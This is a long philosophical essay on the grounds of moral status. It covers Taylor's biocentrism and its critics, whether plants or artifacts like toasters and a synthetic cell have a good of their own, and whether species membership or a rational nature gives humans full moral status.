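The third belief is also descriptive, but it includes the claim that an observer who studies one organism long enough can take its point of view. In a harmless sense, an observer can do this with an oak, by judging events according to whether they help or hinder it. In the ordinary sense, having a point of view means that things seem a certain way to whoever has it, and Taylor doesn't think they seem any way to a tree. Acampora reports Michael Marder's warning that people who empathise with plants end up projecting their own feelings onto them. Taylor needs only the harmless sense, but being able to judge how well an oak is doing doesn't give us a reason to care how well it does.

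The fourth belief, that humans are not inherently superior to other living things, is the first to involve evaluation, and Taylor considers it the most important. He argues that people who rank human abilities highest are judging by what is good for humans. Mathematics matters more than climbing trees in a human life, but not in a monkey's, and a cheetah that ran as slowly as a person would starve. Others say that humans have greater worth because they are human, whatever their abilities. Taylor compares them to people in class-bound societies who thought that nobles deserved more respect by birth. He also finds no good support for human superiority in the Greek view that reason makes humans superior, Descartes's claim that only humans have souls, or the Judeo-Christian hierarchy that runs from God down to stones. He thinks that once people give up the belief in human superiority, they will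 be ready to respect all living things and regard them as having equal inherent worth.

But living things would also be equal if none of them had any worth. To show that they do have worth, Taylor has to start from the worth of human beings, which nearly everyone grants, and claim that no difference between humans and oaks justifies denying it to oaks. Sentientists think the capacity to feel is such a difference, and it is not unique to humans, since mice have it too. Taylor replies that consciousness is valuable only to those who enjoy or need it, and that many organisms live well by the standards of their kind without it. This reply treats consciousness as one more useful ability, like speed, whereas sentientists hold that nothing is of any value *to* an organism that lacks it. Taylor's charge of bias is a stronger objection to ranking humans above dogs than to ranking dogs above oaks.

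He claims that a rational and scientifically informed person who is open to the reality of other organisms' lives would find the outlook acceptable, but he doesn't claim to prove the outlook itself. That may be true, but a microbiologist could accept the first three beliefs and still think that she owes nothing to the bacteria in her dishes.

### Why drought should matter to a stranger

O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, defends the view that natural things have value that does not depend on anybody's valuing them, but he denies that this value by itself obliges anyone to do anything. For example, a gardener may know exactly what is good for aphids and use that knowledge to get rid of them.

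O'Neill concludes that defenders of nature must still show that its value contributes to the well-being of human agents. They can do this without treating oaks as a resource. People care about their friends for their friends' sake, and having friends is also part of a good human life. Caring about living things might be similar. But if a person's reason to water the oak ultimately comes from what makes her own life good, that reason is not enough to give the oak moral status.

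Biocentrists can better reply that sentientists face the same gap. The claim that a dog's pain is bad for the dog does not logically entail that a stranger has a reason to relieve it, and an egoist can accept the first claim and reject the second. Sentientists will say that suffering simply gives everyone a reason, but they have no further fact to offer the egoist. Taylor deliberately gave his theory the same structure as an ethics of respect for persons, which also rests on a way of seeing people and an attitude that fits it. Every explanation of moral concern stops somewhere, and biocentrists stop at the principle that if something is good for a being, this counts in favour of bringing it about. They can add that sentientists apply this principle only to beings that feel, and ought to explain why.

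The missing entailment refutes biocentrism only if it also refutes sentientism. It does not follow that the two views are equally credible. Anyone who has been in pain knows it as something to be rid of, and needs only to accept that other people's pain is the same. Nobody has known drought in that way, and on Taylor's account neither has the oak. A biocentrist might object that this argument favours whatever people can introspect, much as Shepherd suspects that people underrate unconscious minds. The suspicion is fair, but it only makes the case against the oak's moral status less certain and gives no reason to think the oak has it.

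If what is good for a being always counts for something, as biocentrists hold, then there is some reason to leave tuberculosis bacteria alone in a patient's lungs. Most people think there is no such reason, not just that a stronger one outweighs it. A biocentrist has to say that the reason exists but is too slight to notice.

Animal Ethics describes a brain injury that leaves someone alive but permanently unconscious. Most people think that such a life would be worth nothing to them, and that their relatives should not make great sacrifices to prolong it. This is good evidence that merely being alive is not good for the person, but weaker evidence about the organism, because Taylor defines an organism's good without reference to what anything is worth to anyone. People might also oppose the sacrifices even if there were a small reason to keep the body alive, because the sacrifices could outweigh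 it. In a fairer test, the care would require no sacrifice, the patient would have left no wishes, and nobody else would mind either way. It is hard to see what would be lost if the body then died, though a committed biocentrist would think that something was.

### Conflicts between organisms of equal worth

Nobody can live without killing other organisms. Gene Spitler objected that Taylor's outlook makes killing insects and wildflowers as bad as killing people, and Taylor (1983) defended it against this charge in *In Defense of Biocentrism*. His 1986 book starts from duties not to harm wild organisms or interfere with them, and sets out five principles for when these duties conflict with human interests. The teaching notes *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism* summarise these principles.

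| Principle | What it permits or requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | People may protect their lives and basic health against dangerous organisms, if they try to avoid the conflict and use the least harmful means | Treating an infection |
| Proportionality | People may not sacrifice an organism's life or health for lesser human interests that treat it as a mere instrument | No killing of elephants for ivory piano keys |
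| Minimum wrong | People may pursue important projects that are compatible with respect for nature, in the way that wrongs the fewest organisms | Siting a library so that builders fell as few trees as possible |
| Distributive justice | People should share the Earth's resources fairly with other species | Leaving water in a river for its wildlife |
| Restitutive justice | People should make amends in proportion to the harm they do | A timber company protecting wild land |

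Taylor recommends a vegetarian diet, although his principles give a cow no more worth than a carrot and so no greater claim to be spared. His reason is that growing food for people takes less land than growing feed for animals, which leaves more land for other living things.

Self-defence fits well with equal worth, since people may defend themselves even against an innocent human attacker. Building the library is much harder to justify, because it kills trees for education rather than survival. A city may not kill a few people to clear a site for a library, even if it keeps the number down and makes amends afterwards. If a tree's worth equals a person's, it is unclear why the city may do this to trees. Taylor could appeal to his view that humans have moral rights and plants do not. But he would then need to explain why only humans have this protection, without bringing back the human superiority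 he rejected.

Restitution is also a difficulty for Taylor's theory, because planting young oaks does nothing for the oaks that the builders felled. Replanting would make sense as restitution if the forest or the species were the victim, but the theory is primarily about individuals.

Animal Ethics describes a hospital whose biocentric ethics committee refuses to give an infected animal antibiotics because the treatment would kill so many bacteria. This is an objection to biocentrists who add up the good of separate organisms, but not all of them do. Taylor's principle of self-defence doesn't depend on the number of lives, and a similar rule that allowed people to defend others would let a vet treat the animal, just as someone may protect one human victim from several attackers.

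### Giving plants very little weight

Other biocentrists avoid these problems by giving up equality. Robin Attfield gives moral standing to all living things but lets their importance vary with their capacities, so a single plant may count for almost nothing. Gary Varner thinks that the death of a being with desires is generally worse than that of a being without them. Acampora credits plants with "proto-considerability", which means that they matter more than stones but animals' interests can outweigh theirs.

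In *Plants in Ethics*, Kallhoff (2022) bases the moral standing of plants on their capacity to flourish. She rejects what she calls the kinship thesis, that only beings akin to persons belong to the moral universe. She starts from what is distinctive about plants, including their reactions to stress, while Taylor relies more on what plants and people have in common. Her approach avoids making plants' standing depend on their resemblance to us, but it gives up one of Taylor's ways of persuading people who already value human life.

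Animal Ethics objects that biocentrism is no longer biocentrism if it gives sentient beings extra weight. That depends on how one uses the word, and the definition above allows degrees. It also objects that adding a bad criterion to a good one cannot produce a sound view, but this assumes that being alive is a bad criterion. A third objection is stronger. If important human interests override the interests of bacteria because humans are sentient, then the interests of other sentient animals must override them too, so a biocentrist has no good reason to make an exception only for humans.

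The large number of organisms raises a further problem. If every bacterium has some tiny weight and the weights add up, then enough bacteria outweigh a child, and a course of antibiotics can kill billions. A biocentrist could instead hold that no number of bacteria outweighs the serious interests of a sentient being. That protects the child, but the biocentrist must then decide which interests are serious. If a dog's wish to dig outranks a bed of rare orchids, the orchids' moral status will hardly ever affect what anyone should do.

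Weaker versions of biocentrism would still require a good reason for destroying a living thing. A bored walker who slashes at a sapling with a stick has no such reason. This makes these versions much easier to believe than Taylor's. It also makes them hard to test, because a sentientist who thinks the slashing shows bad character will give the walker the same advice.

### How a Swiss committee divided

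The Swiss constitution requires people to take the "dignity of living beings" into account when they handle plants. The Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology (ECNH), which the Swiss government set up in 1998, had the task of explaining what this means, and it published *The dignity of living beings with regard to plants* in 2008. The committee's members tried to start from examples, as one can with animals, but their intuitions about plants differed too much. They could agree only that nobody should harm or destroy plants arbitrarily, meaning without a rational reason.

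The committee's example was a farmer who has mown a field to feed his animals and then, on his way home, beheads flowers with his scythe. Everyone on the committee condemned this, but only a majority did so because they thought he does something bad to the flowers themselves. The case, like the secret felling of the last oak, does not by itself show whether the plant has been wronged.

The members then worked through the theoretical positions step by step, and the ECNH recorded how they divided:

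| Issue | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plants | Have inherent worth (a clear majority) | Have none |
| Plant collectives, such as a forest or a meadow | Have no inherent worth (a clear majority) | Have inherent worth |
| Using plants when no species or plant community is in danger | People may not simply do as they please (a great majority) | People may, if they do not act arbitrarily |
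| Making plants unable to reproduce and adapt | An absolute ban may be appropriate (a slight majority) | No absolute ban |

A clear majority also took the biocentric position that living organisms count for their own sake because they are alive. The committee's vocabulary may have made this position a little easier to accept. The committee used "own interests" and "good of its own" as synonyms, and took a being to have a good of its own if people can injure it. Anyone who agreed that a scythe injures a flower had therefore granted that flowers have interests in this wide sense. Inherent worth was a further step, which the minority declined to take. The vote shows that biocentrism can persuade people outside environmental philosophy who have spent years on the subject, though it is not much evidence about who was right.

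### Whether plants feel anything

Some members of the committee did not rule out that plants are sentient, while a minority saw no good grounds for thinking they are. This dispute is separate from biocentrism, because if oaks could suffer, they would have moral status because of a psychological feature, as dogs do.

The case for plant sentience has become more detailed. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo reviewed it in 2023 and argued that scientists should take the possibility seriously. Plants send electrical signals through their tissues, and anaesthetics suppress some of their responses. A Venus flytrap appears to count touches on its trigger hairs before it closes, and tomato plants emit airborne sounds when they are cut or dry out.

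Many of the researchers who replied were unconvinced. Plants have no brain, and there is no evidence that they bring information together in one place. Physiology alone may explain their behaviour, and a plant that stops responding under anaesthetic did not necessarily feel anything before. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who works on animal and machine minds, asked for evidence that bears directly on sentience, because complex processing can occur without sentience. If sentience comes in degrees, plants might still have a very faint form, but nobody has yet shown that they feel anything.

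A third position falls between biocentrism and plant sentience. Acampora describes Chauncey Maher's argument that every living thing has at least a minimal mind, because it maintains itself and some things in its surroundings are significant for it. If Maher is right, everything alive has a psychological feature, and a view that bases moral status on minds could cover exactly the organisms Taylor wanted to protect. The two views would still differ on why an oak matters. Acampora thinks Maher's argument establishes "minds" only in a stretched sense. He accepts that plants are intelligent, because they process information in sophisticated ways, but denies that they have a will or a self. Taylor's argument would apply even to an oak with no mental life.

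## Whether artifacts share the good that plants have

Taylor and many other biocentrists explain an oak's good by the ends that its activities serve. The function of its roots, for example, is to take up water. But a toaster's parts have functions too. The element browns the bread and the spring lifts it out, and a broken spring is a fault even if the owner never notices. If functions give the oak a good of its own, biocentrists have to explain why the toaster's functions don't give it one.

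Feinberg similarly compared plants to cars. According to Holm (2012), *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, he thought that a plant needs water only in the way a car needs petrol, and that plants have functions only because of the interests people take in them. The claim about functions is hard to believe of wild oaks, whose roots were taking up water long before there were people. But to reject it, biocentrists need an account of functions that does not mention human purposes, and many have borrowed one from the philosophy of biology.

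### Why hearts are for pumping

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but nobody thinks that hearts are for thumping. The *selected-effects account* explains the difference by looking at history:

1. In an ancestral population, animals differed in how well their hearts moved blood.
2. Animals with better pumps tended to leave more offspring, which inherited similar hearts.
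3. Animals have hearts today partly because earlier hearts pumped.
4. The thumping accompanied the pumping but did not help animals survive, so it does not explain why they have hearts.
5. The function of a heart is the effect that explains why animals have hearts, and that effect is pumping.

This account also explains how a part can malfunction. A heart that has stopped pumping has the same ancestry as any other heart, so its function is still to pump, and it is defective because it doesn't. Accounts based only on what parts do now have trouble explaining this. Christopher Boorse identified a part's function with its statistically normal contribution to survival and reproduction. Holm points out that, on this view, if most people suddenly went blind, eyes would no longer have the function of seeing.

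Gary Varner used the selected-effects account to defend biocentrism in 1998, and John Basl later refined the idea. On Basl's definitions, which Moosavi quotes in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, something is one of an organism's ends if there was selection for it, at the level of individual organisms, in the population from which the organism descends. Whatever promotes one of those ends is good for the organism, and whatever frustrates one is bad for it. For example, oaks whose roots found water outlived and outbred those whose roots did not, so taking up water is one of an oak's ends and drought is bad for it. As biocentrists wanted, these definitions don't depend on anyone's wishes or require a mind.

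### A toaster, a program and a bacterium

An engineer designing a toaster tries or imagines several parts and keeps the spring because it lifts the bread. The lifting therefore explains why the toaster has a spring, much as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Basl argues in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that design is also a selection process, although it works through intentions and needs no variation or inheritance.

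He adds that designers can also create functions by setting up a process that mimics natural selection, as breeders and some computer simulations do. Suppose an engineer wants a program that plans routes for delivery vans. She generates a thousand random variants, keeps those that find the shortest routes, copies them with small changes, and repeats this for many generations. The final program contains code that nobody wrote and perhaps nobody understands. That code is there because it shortened routes, so on the selected-effects account its function is to shorten routes.

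Organisms made in a laboratory are harder to classify because they are both living things and artifacts. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome. *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?* (Douglas, Powell and Savulescu 2013) describes how the scientists assembled a slightly altered copy of one species' genome from simple chemicals and put it into a bacterium of another species, whose own genetic material they had removed. Most of that cell was still a product of evolution, so Holm imagines a cell called Arto that researchers build entirely from non-living materials. Arto has a membrane, a metabolism and a genome, and it can survive and reproduce in a dish, but its makers have not programmed it to do anything for them. If its membrane tears, it dies, and the tear seems to be bad for Arto just as it would be for a yeast cell.

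### The dilemma

In *The good of non-sentient entities*, Basl and Sandler extend an argument about laboratory organisms to household goods. They argue that an oak has its parts because of what such parts did in the past, that anything with parts like that is directed at ends, and that anything directed at ends has a good of its own. Each step applies equally to Arto, the route planner and the toaster.

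If biocentrists accept the reasoning, toasters have a good of their own and therefore moral status, since biocentrists infer moral status from having such a good. If they instead deny that selected functions give a thing a good, they can no longer explain why drought is bad for oaks. Basl and Sandler would rather accept that artifacts have a good. They suggest that soaking in water would be bad for iron pans even if human beings had died out. They soften this by adding, as Taylor and O'Neill did, that a thing's having a good does not by itself oblige anyone to promote it.

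Basl (2019), in *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, turns this into a case against biocentrism. He argues that plants have a welfare and that even simple artifacts have one in the same sense. Anyone who thinks that a plant's welfare matters morally should therefore accept what he calls *teleocentrism*, the view that the welfare of everything with ends matters. He then rejects teleocentrism by appeal to cases. In one, the last woman on Earth is deciding whether to destroy her remaining artifacts before she dies, and Basl judges that she has no obligation to spare them. He concludes that welfare of this kind has no direct moral importance in either artifacts or plants.

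Moosavi objects that the case does not show why the woman may destroy her artifacts. Perhaps their interests don't matter, as Basl thinks, or perhaps they have none. This is a good objection to Basl's claim that toasters have a welfare, but it does not save biocentrism. If oaks and toasters are alike in the relevant way, and toasters have no interests, then oaks have none either. Biocentrists therefore need a relevant difference between oaks and toasters that also groups Arto with oaks.

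### Whether origin matters

Varner answered that only natural selection creates biological functions. This excludes the toaster and the route planner, but it also excludes Arto. On his view, nothing goes wrong for Arto when its membrane tears, because no ancestor of Arto survived by having a membrane. Varner accepted that his case for biocentrism was incomplete in this respect. Holm also finds it odd that a cell's good would depend on how much its relatives had varied, since Arto's descendants could acquire interests only if they came to differ in ways that affected their survival.

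As a test for having a good, natural selection also seems to include too much. Mark Bedau has argued that clay crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection, since they copy their structure with variations that affect how well they persist and spread. Yet hardly anyone thinks clay has a good of its own. The test may also exclude too much. Dunnington, in a review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, remarks that if only natural selection could supply ends, organisms designed by God would have none, which would be an odd position for a biocentrist.

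Some environmental philosophers attach moral weight to natural origin. In *Synthetic Biology*, Preston finds this idea in Aldo Leopold and Holmes Rolston, two well-known writers on the value of wild nature. Natural origin may be a reason to prefer a wild oak to a manufactured one. But it does not explain why drought would be bad for the wild oak and not for the manufactured one, so it does not support the claim that organisms matter because they have a good of their own.

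Basl's broader account handles Arto, because Arto's makers selected its membrane, but the account's reliance on a history of selection still causes a problem. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of an oak. The duplicate takes up water and heals its wounds, yet it has no history of selection, so on Basl's account it has no ends and drought is not bad for it. Basl defends a similar verdict about a man who throws gears over his shoulder and happens to produce something just like a clock, which Basl says does not have the end of telling time. This is plausible for the clock, because having that end seems to require someone who wants to know the time, but much less plausible for the oak, which would wither in a drought exactly as its neighbours do.

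### Organisms that maintain themselves

Holm proposes to ignore history and look at how an organism works now. On his definition, a non-sentient organism has an interest in whatever contributes to its self-maintenance. He relies on the *organisational account* of function, developed by Matteo Mossio and others, on which a part has a function if it helps maintain the system that maintains it. A heart, for example, pumps the blood that feeds the body's cells, including the heart's own. Arto has interests under Holm's definition because its membrane lets in the materials that the cell uses to repair the membrane. The oak from the swamp has interests too, but a toaster does not, because it does nothing to maintain itself.

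Basl and Sandler doubt that self-maintenance separates organisms from machines, since a computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and quarantines infected files. But a computer does not make its own fans, whereas a cell makes its own membrane. Self-production does distinguish living things from present-day household machines, and it seems closer than ancestry to what people mean when they say an oak has a life of its own.

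But candle flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves. A flame's heat vaporises the wax it burns and draws in fresh oxygen. Holm mentions that one could exclude flames by requiring the system to produce distinct structures that each contribute something different to its survival. Justin Garson replied to such restrictions with the example of panic disorder. An attack leaves the sufferer anxiously watching her body, which makes another attack more likely, and she avoids the places where she might learn that her fears are unfounded. The disorder has several distinct parts that help to perpetuate it, but nobody thinks it has a good.

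Holm would rather accept that flames have interests, and he leaves open whether those interests matter morally. His position is consistent, but like Basl, he gives up the inference from having interests to having moral status. In *Teleology and biocentrism* (2017), he returned to the question of whether the organisational account could still help biocentrists.

His definition also fits some plants badly. Many agaves flower once and then die, so flowering does not help the individual plant maintain itself. Taylor would say that an agave that flowers has completed its normal life cycle and done well. A biocentrist could add reproduction to the definition, but would then need a reason for counting it as part of the plant's own good.

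### Whether an artifact's ends belong to its makers

Taylor replied in his 1986 book that machines borrow their goals from people, while organisms have goals of their own. Basl and Sandler considered two meanings of "borrow". If it means that someone made the thing for a use, then plants bred for a use have borrowed goals too. Growers developed blueberry bushes to bear more and tastier fruit, yet alkaline soil is bad for the bushes and not just for the growers. If it means that one cannot explain the goals without mentioning somebody else's intentions, then people can have borrowed goals. If a woman wants to be a musician because her parents steered her towards music from birth, the ambition is still hers.

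Douglas and colleagues also give an example to show that a maker's purposes do not determine what is good for the thing made. Suppose scientists build a chimpanzee embryo from scratch, solely to use the adult animal in medical experiments. A docile chimpanzee that was a good model of human disease would serve their purpose perfectly, but it would be strange to say that it was therefore functioning well.

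Moosavi thinks that Taylor was nevertheless right and offers a better reading of him. A car carries people and also makes noise. Transport is its function, and noise a side effect, because people want transport. Without some connection to human ends, the car would still have these effects, but it would not be supposed to do anything. Moosavi's point is about what makes something an end at all, whereas Basl and Sandler were asking where the end came from. Arto's makers caused it to exist, but its survival and growth would still be ends if they lost all interest in it.

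She combines this with a different theory of function, which holds that calling something a function already assumes that it benefits someone or something. A heart's pumping benefits the animal, and a toaster's browning benefits whoever eats the toast. A wild oak's roots have a function even if they benefit nobody else, so she infers that the beneficiary is the oak. Her theory also explains why hearts have functions but no interests of their own. It is less clear on Basl's approach why the heart itself does not benefit from pumping.

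The table shows how these proposals classify the cases. Some entries are inferred from the principle behind the proposal. "Yes" means the thing has a good of its own.

| Case | Natural selection only (Varner) | Any selection, including design (Basl) | Self-maintenance (Holm) | Ends that need no outside beneficiary (Moosavi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild oak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toaster | No | Yes | No | No |
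| Route-planning program | No | Yes | No | No |
| Arto, the laboratory cell | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oak produced by chance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hurricane | No | No | Yes, unless he adds a restriction | No |

Moosavi's classification is the one biocentrists want, but her theory assumes that functions have beneficiaries and then looks for the most suitable one, rather than deriving the oak's good from facts about roots and water. She acknowledges that the argument only brings out what people already accept when they ascribe functions to organisms. A sentientist can reply that when botanists talk about the function of roots, they mean only that roots help trees survive and reproduce, and need not think that anything benefits in a sense that could matter morally. Many philosophers of biology would agree with the sentientist about what botanists mean.

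Digital organisms would be another difficulty. Suppose a researcher runs a simulation in which programs persist only if they copy themselves, and then forgets about it. The copying no longer serves anyone's purposes. If the programs' ends are now as independent as Arto's, Moosavi's argument seems to imply that the programs have a good of their own. If their ends are not that independent, biocentrists need to say what the programs lack. Answering that the programs are not alive would only repeat the view biocentrists are trying to defend.

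Her criticism of the other accounts is harder to answer. She borrows Bedau's example of a stick that floats down a river, comes to rest against a rock, and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick stays because of something it does, but nobody thinks that being pinned is good for it. Similarly, the history of a trait doesn't establish that the trait is good for its owner, a problem that already weakened Goodpaster's argument about what sentience evolved for. Douglas and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured hostility to outsiders in humans, and they find it implausible that others therefore have a moral reason to protect that hostility.

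### Giving artifacts a negligible status

A biocentrist could also stop looking for a difference and grant that toasters have moral status, but so little that it never affects what anyone should do. Arto poses no problem for this view, since it would have a little status too. The view also resembles what the more moderate biocentrists already say about individual plants.

But it is hard to make the toaster's status negligible without doing the same to the oak's. If the toaster counts for almost nothing because nothing matters to it, the same is true of the oak. A biocentrist could reply that the oak counts for more because it is alive, or wild, or makes its own parts, but then the difference in status depends on that further feature, and the biocentrist still has to explain why it matters. Taylor faces a worse problem than the moderates, because he held that everything with inherent worth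 has it equally. If he granted toasters inherent worth because they have ends, he would have to grant them as much as people have.

The view that artifacts have negligible moral status faces the same objection as biocentrism did with tuberculosis bacteria. Most people would say there is not even a slight reason to spare an unwanted toaster for its own sake. If they are right, having parts with functions is not enough for moral status.

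### What the dilemma leaves standing

If Basl is right that toasters have a good if oaks do, having functions does not confer moral status, and biocentrists lose their most detailed explanation of how a mindless organism could matter for its own sake. Self-production still distinguishes organisms from toasters, but nobody has yet shown why it should give anyone else a reason to care about an organism. Basl expects the practical effects on conservation to be modest, because so many other beings depend on plants. He thinks his argument also undermines attempts to base rights for nonconscious machines on their having ends.

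This helps sentientists less than they might hope. Basl agrees with biocentrists that plants have a welfare, so if he is right, some beings without minds have interests. Lee and others who hold that everything with a welfare has moral status would then have to give up that principle or restrict it to beings that can feel.

The argument also applies only to those who base the oak's moral status on its functions. Dunnington notes that a religious biocentrist could appeal to God's purposes for living things, and that others could deny that a being needs a welfare to have moral status. Someone who thinks that a human embryo matters because it is human, or that a patient who will never wake matters because of her ties to her family, does not rely on a theory of function, and neither claim implies that a toaster has moral status.

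## Membership in the human species or a rational kind

Many people think that a human embryo matters for its own sake because it is human, not because of any theory about the functions of its cells. Far more people, including many who disagree about embryos, believe that newborn babies and people with very severe cognitive disabilities have full moral status, and that animals with similar minds do not.

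This belief affects what research people allow. Scientists use other primates in painful and often lethal experiments, and most people accept this if the research could benefit human health enough. The rules for human subjects are much stricter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains, people with cognitive disabilities may take part in potentially harmful research only if they are likely to benefit, the risk is negligible, and their legal representatives consent. These rules protect them even if they understand the research no better than a monkey would.

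People usually justify the special status of human beings by pointing out that they are rational, as Bauer and Svolba note in *Justice at the Margins*. But newborn babies cannot reason about what to do, and some people will never be able to.

### The argument from marginal cases

Philosophers have turned this difficulty into an argument about animals. They call it the *argument from marginal cases*, a name many people dislike because it puts disabled people at the margin of humanity. One version runs as follows:

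1. All conscious human beings have full moral status, including those with the most severe cognitive disabilities.
2. Some of these human beings have, throughout their lives, mental capacities similar to those of some animals.
3. If two beings have similar mental capacities throughout their lives, they have the same moral status.
4. So some animals have full moral status.

Someone who rejects the conclusion because they believe no dog has full moral status, but who accepts the second and third premises, must conclude that some conscious human beings lack it too. McMahan (2000), in *Animal Ethics*, concludes that people who want consistent beliefs must either find a basis for human superiority other than psychology or stop believing in a fundamental moral difference between all humans and all animals. He later recommended a compromise in which people would change their beliefs about animals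 more than their beliefs about disabled people.

Eva Kittay, a philosopher who has written extensively about disability, rejects the second premise. She sees no reason to assume that any human being's mind is so limited. McMahan answers that such people very probably exist, because the brain develops gradually before and after birth and its development can stop at any stage. Even if he is right, they are hard to identify. *In defence of sentient rights* (Cochrane 2026) cites brain scans that found awareness in some patients whom doctors had diagnosed as permanently vegetative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability suggests that everyone should therefore presume that every human being has full moral status. This would protect people from terrible mistakes, but it would not explain why someone has full status if her mind really is as limited as it seems. The entry also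 concedes that better tests might one day remove the reason for the presumption.

Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argue that we can be more certain that all humans are equal, and superior to other animals, than we can be of any argument to the contrary. If so, the third premise is probably false. But we could be certain of this without knowing what makes the premise false, or what a severely disabled child has that a dog lacks.

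A non-psychological ground of moral status would defeat the third premise only if the child had it, the dog lacked it, and it was important enough to raise the child to full status. If being alive gave every organism some moral status, for example, the child and the dog would both have it, and the argument would still work. Being human is the obvious candidate for a ground that defeats the premise, so anyone who uses this argument on behalf of animals has to take a position on whether it does.

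### Being human

The simplest proposal is that every member of *Homo sapiens* has full moral status. The philosopher Stanley Benn also made membership necessary, but this would exclude intelligent aliens, whom most people would want to include. On the more plausible version, a being has full moral status if it has sophisticated mental capacities *or* is human.

Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao’s Genetic Account*, recommends a modest form of this proposal. He says that being human is one of many things that can matter morally, and that the capacity to feel or the potential for moral agency might matter more. He uses the everyday idea of a human being rather than a biologist's definition. This helps him answer an objection from Clarke and Savulescu, who point out that species evolve into one another, so some organisms belong to no particular species.

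Critics object that the species boundary is morally arbitrary. Cochrane compares belonging to a species to having green eyes. Being human affects most people's lives far more than eye colour does, which makes the comparison seem unfair, but it does so largely because humans typically think, speak, and care about one another. Defenders of the proposal need to explain the moral status of a human child who will never do most of these things.

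Suppose Martians are as intelligent as we are, but a permanent disability leaves one Martian child with the same mental capacities as a severely disabled human child. Both children belong to species whose members can usually reason. If being human is what matters, only the human child has full moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the grounds of moral status calls this difference unacceptably arbitrary. Grau could add being a Martian to his list of sufficient conditions, but he would then need to explain why being a Martian belongs on the list and being a dog does not, and the natural explanation is that Martians are typically rational.

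### Belonging to a rational species

The philosophers Carl Cohen and John Finnis hold that a being has full moral status if members of its species are typically rational. T. M. Scanlon may hold this view too. He thinks we must be able to justify our actions to any being "of a kind that is normally capable of judgment-sensitive attitudes". These are attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, that a being can form or give up in response to reasons. On this proposal, the disabled Martian has the same status as the disabled human, and both humans and Martians must respect that status.

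The proposal relies on psychology, because membership in a species gives someone moral status only if the species' members typically have certain mental capacities. The ground of moral status is still non-psychological as defined above, because the disabled child need not have those capacities herself.

McMahan's *Superchimps* are a problem for the rational-kind proposal. He imagines a chimpanzee that acquires the mental capacities of a ten-year-old human, perhaps through gene editing. This animal plausibly has full moral status, which the proposal can accommodate if it also counts a being's own capacities. But if Superchimps came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, chimpanzees would typically be rational, and on this proposal the ordinary ones would gain full moral status without changing in any way.

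Defenders can reply that what is normal for a species does not depend on how many of its members have the trait. If a disease destroyed most people's ability to reason, reasoning would still be normal for humans, and its victims would be ill. Something else must then determine what is normal. Evolutionary history might, just as it determines the function of a heart on the selected-effects account, but this raises the question of why that history should matter morally.

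The reply does not help if the Superchimps become a separate species. Suppose one of their young is born with a disability that leaves it with the same mental capacities as an ordinary chimpanzee. The proposal gives full moral status to the disabled Superchimp but not to the chimpanzee, although the two may differ only in species.

The case for using species may be stronger in law. Raffael Fasel proposes that states give basic legal rights to whole species, including some non-human ones, because a system based on individual abilities would leave vulnerable humans unprotected. Cochrane agrees that the law cannot assess every individual separately, but thinks the relevant group should be sentient beings. Even if Fasel's system would work better, that would give legislators a reason to adopt it without showing that belonging to a species gives anyone moral status.

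### A rational nature from conception

Patrick Lee (not the Lee who defended sentientism above) and Robert George try to avoid relying on what other members of a species can do. They distinguish the capacities a being can exercise now or soon from a *basic natural capacity*, which it has because of the kind of thing it is. A newborn cannot yet reason, but on their view she has had the basic capacity to do so since she was an embryo, and having that capacity herself gives her full moral status.

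Frantz, Rego and Barbas (2025), in *Reclaiming human dignity*, defend a similar view of medical ethics. They hold that a human being is a single substance, both bodily and rational, and has dignity from conception until natural death. They object to basing dignity on autonomy, abilities, or recognition by others, because people can lose all of these when they most need protection. They say that someone who is asleep or in a coma keeps her rational nature even though she cannot use her reason. DiSilvestro (2019) similarly distinguishes potential persons from persons with potential. On this view, an embryo is already a person but has yet to develop the ability to do what persons usually do.

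The comparison with sleep is persuasive because a sleeping woman has a brain that lets her reason when she wakes. The same may be true of someone in a coma, and a healthy embryo will develop such a brain. But an infant with anencephaly, who is born without the higher brain, will never have a brain that could enable it to think. If this infant has a basic capacity to reason, that seems to be only because it is human. A defender can insist that the capacity is real and that the missing brain merely prevents its use, but then it is unclear how having the capacity differs from belonging to a kind whose members usually reason.

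The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for any view that bases moral status on membership in a rational kind. If members must be able to become rational, many severely disabled people are excluded. Without that requirement, membership no longer depends on the capacities that made the kind seem important.

The dilemma also affects whether the view counts as grounding moral status in a psychological feature. Lee and George could say that a basic capacity to reason is such a feature, but an organism can have this capacity without ever having a mental state or the physical means to produce one. In the case of the anencephalic infant, the ground of moral status is better classified as non-psychological.

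### The genetic basis for moral agency

Liao (2010), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, looks for a physical feature that nearly all human beings have and that other beings could have too. He proposes the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes that underlie the capacity to act on moral reasons. Liao holds that a being with these genes is a *rightholder*, a higher status than a turtle's. If a driver could save either a normal adult human or a turtle from oncoming traffic, but not both, Liao thinks the driver ought to save the human because the human is a rightholder.

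Having the genes is sufficient but not necessary for this status. The genes must be active and working together in the organism, so human DNA in a test tube does not qualify. The being does not have to be a moral agent, have the potential to become one, or belong to a species whose normal members are moral agents. Liao accepts physical substitutes for genes, so an alien or an artificial intelligence could qualify.

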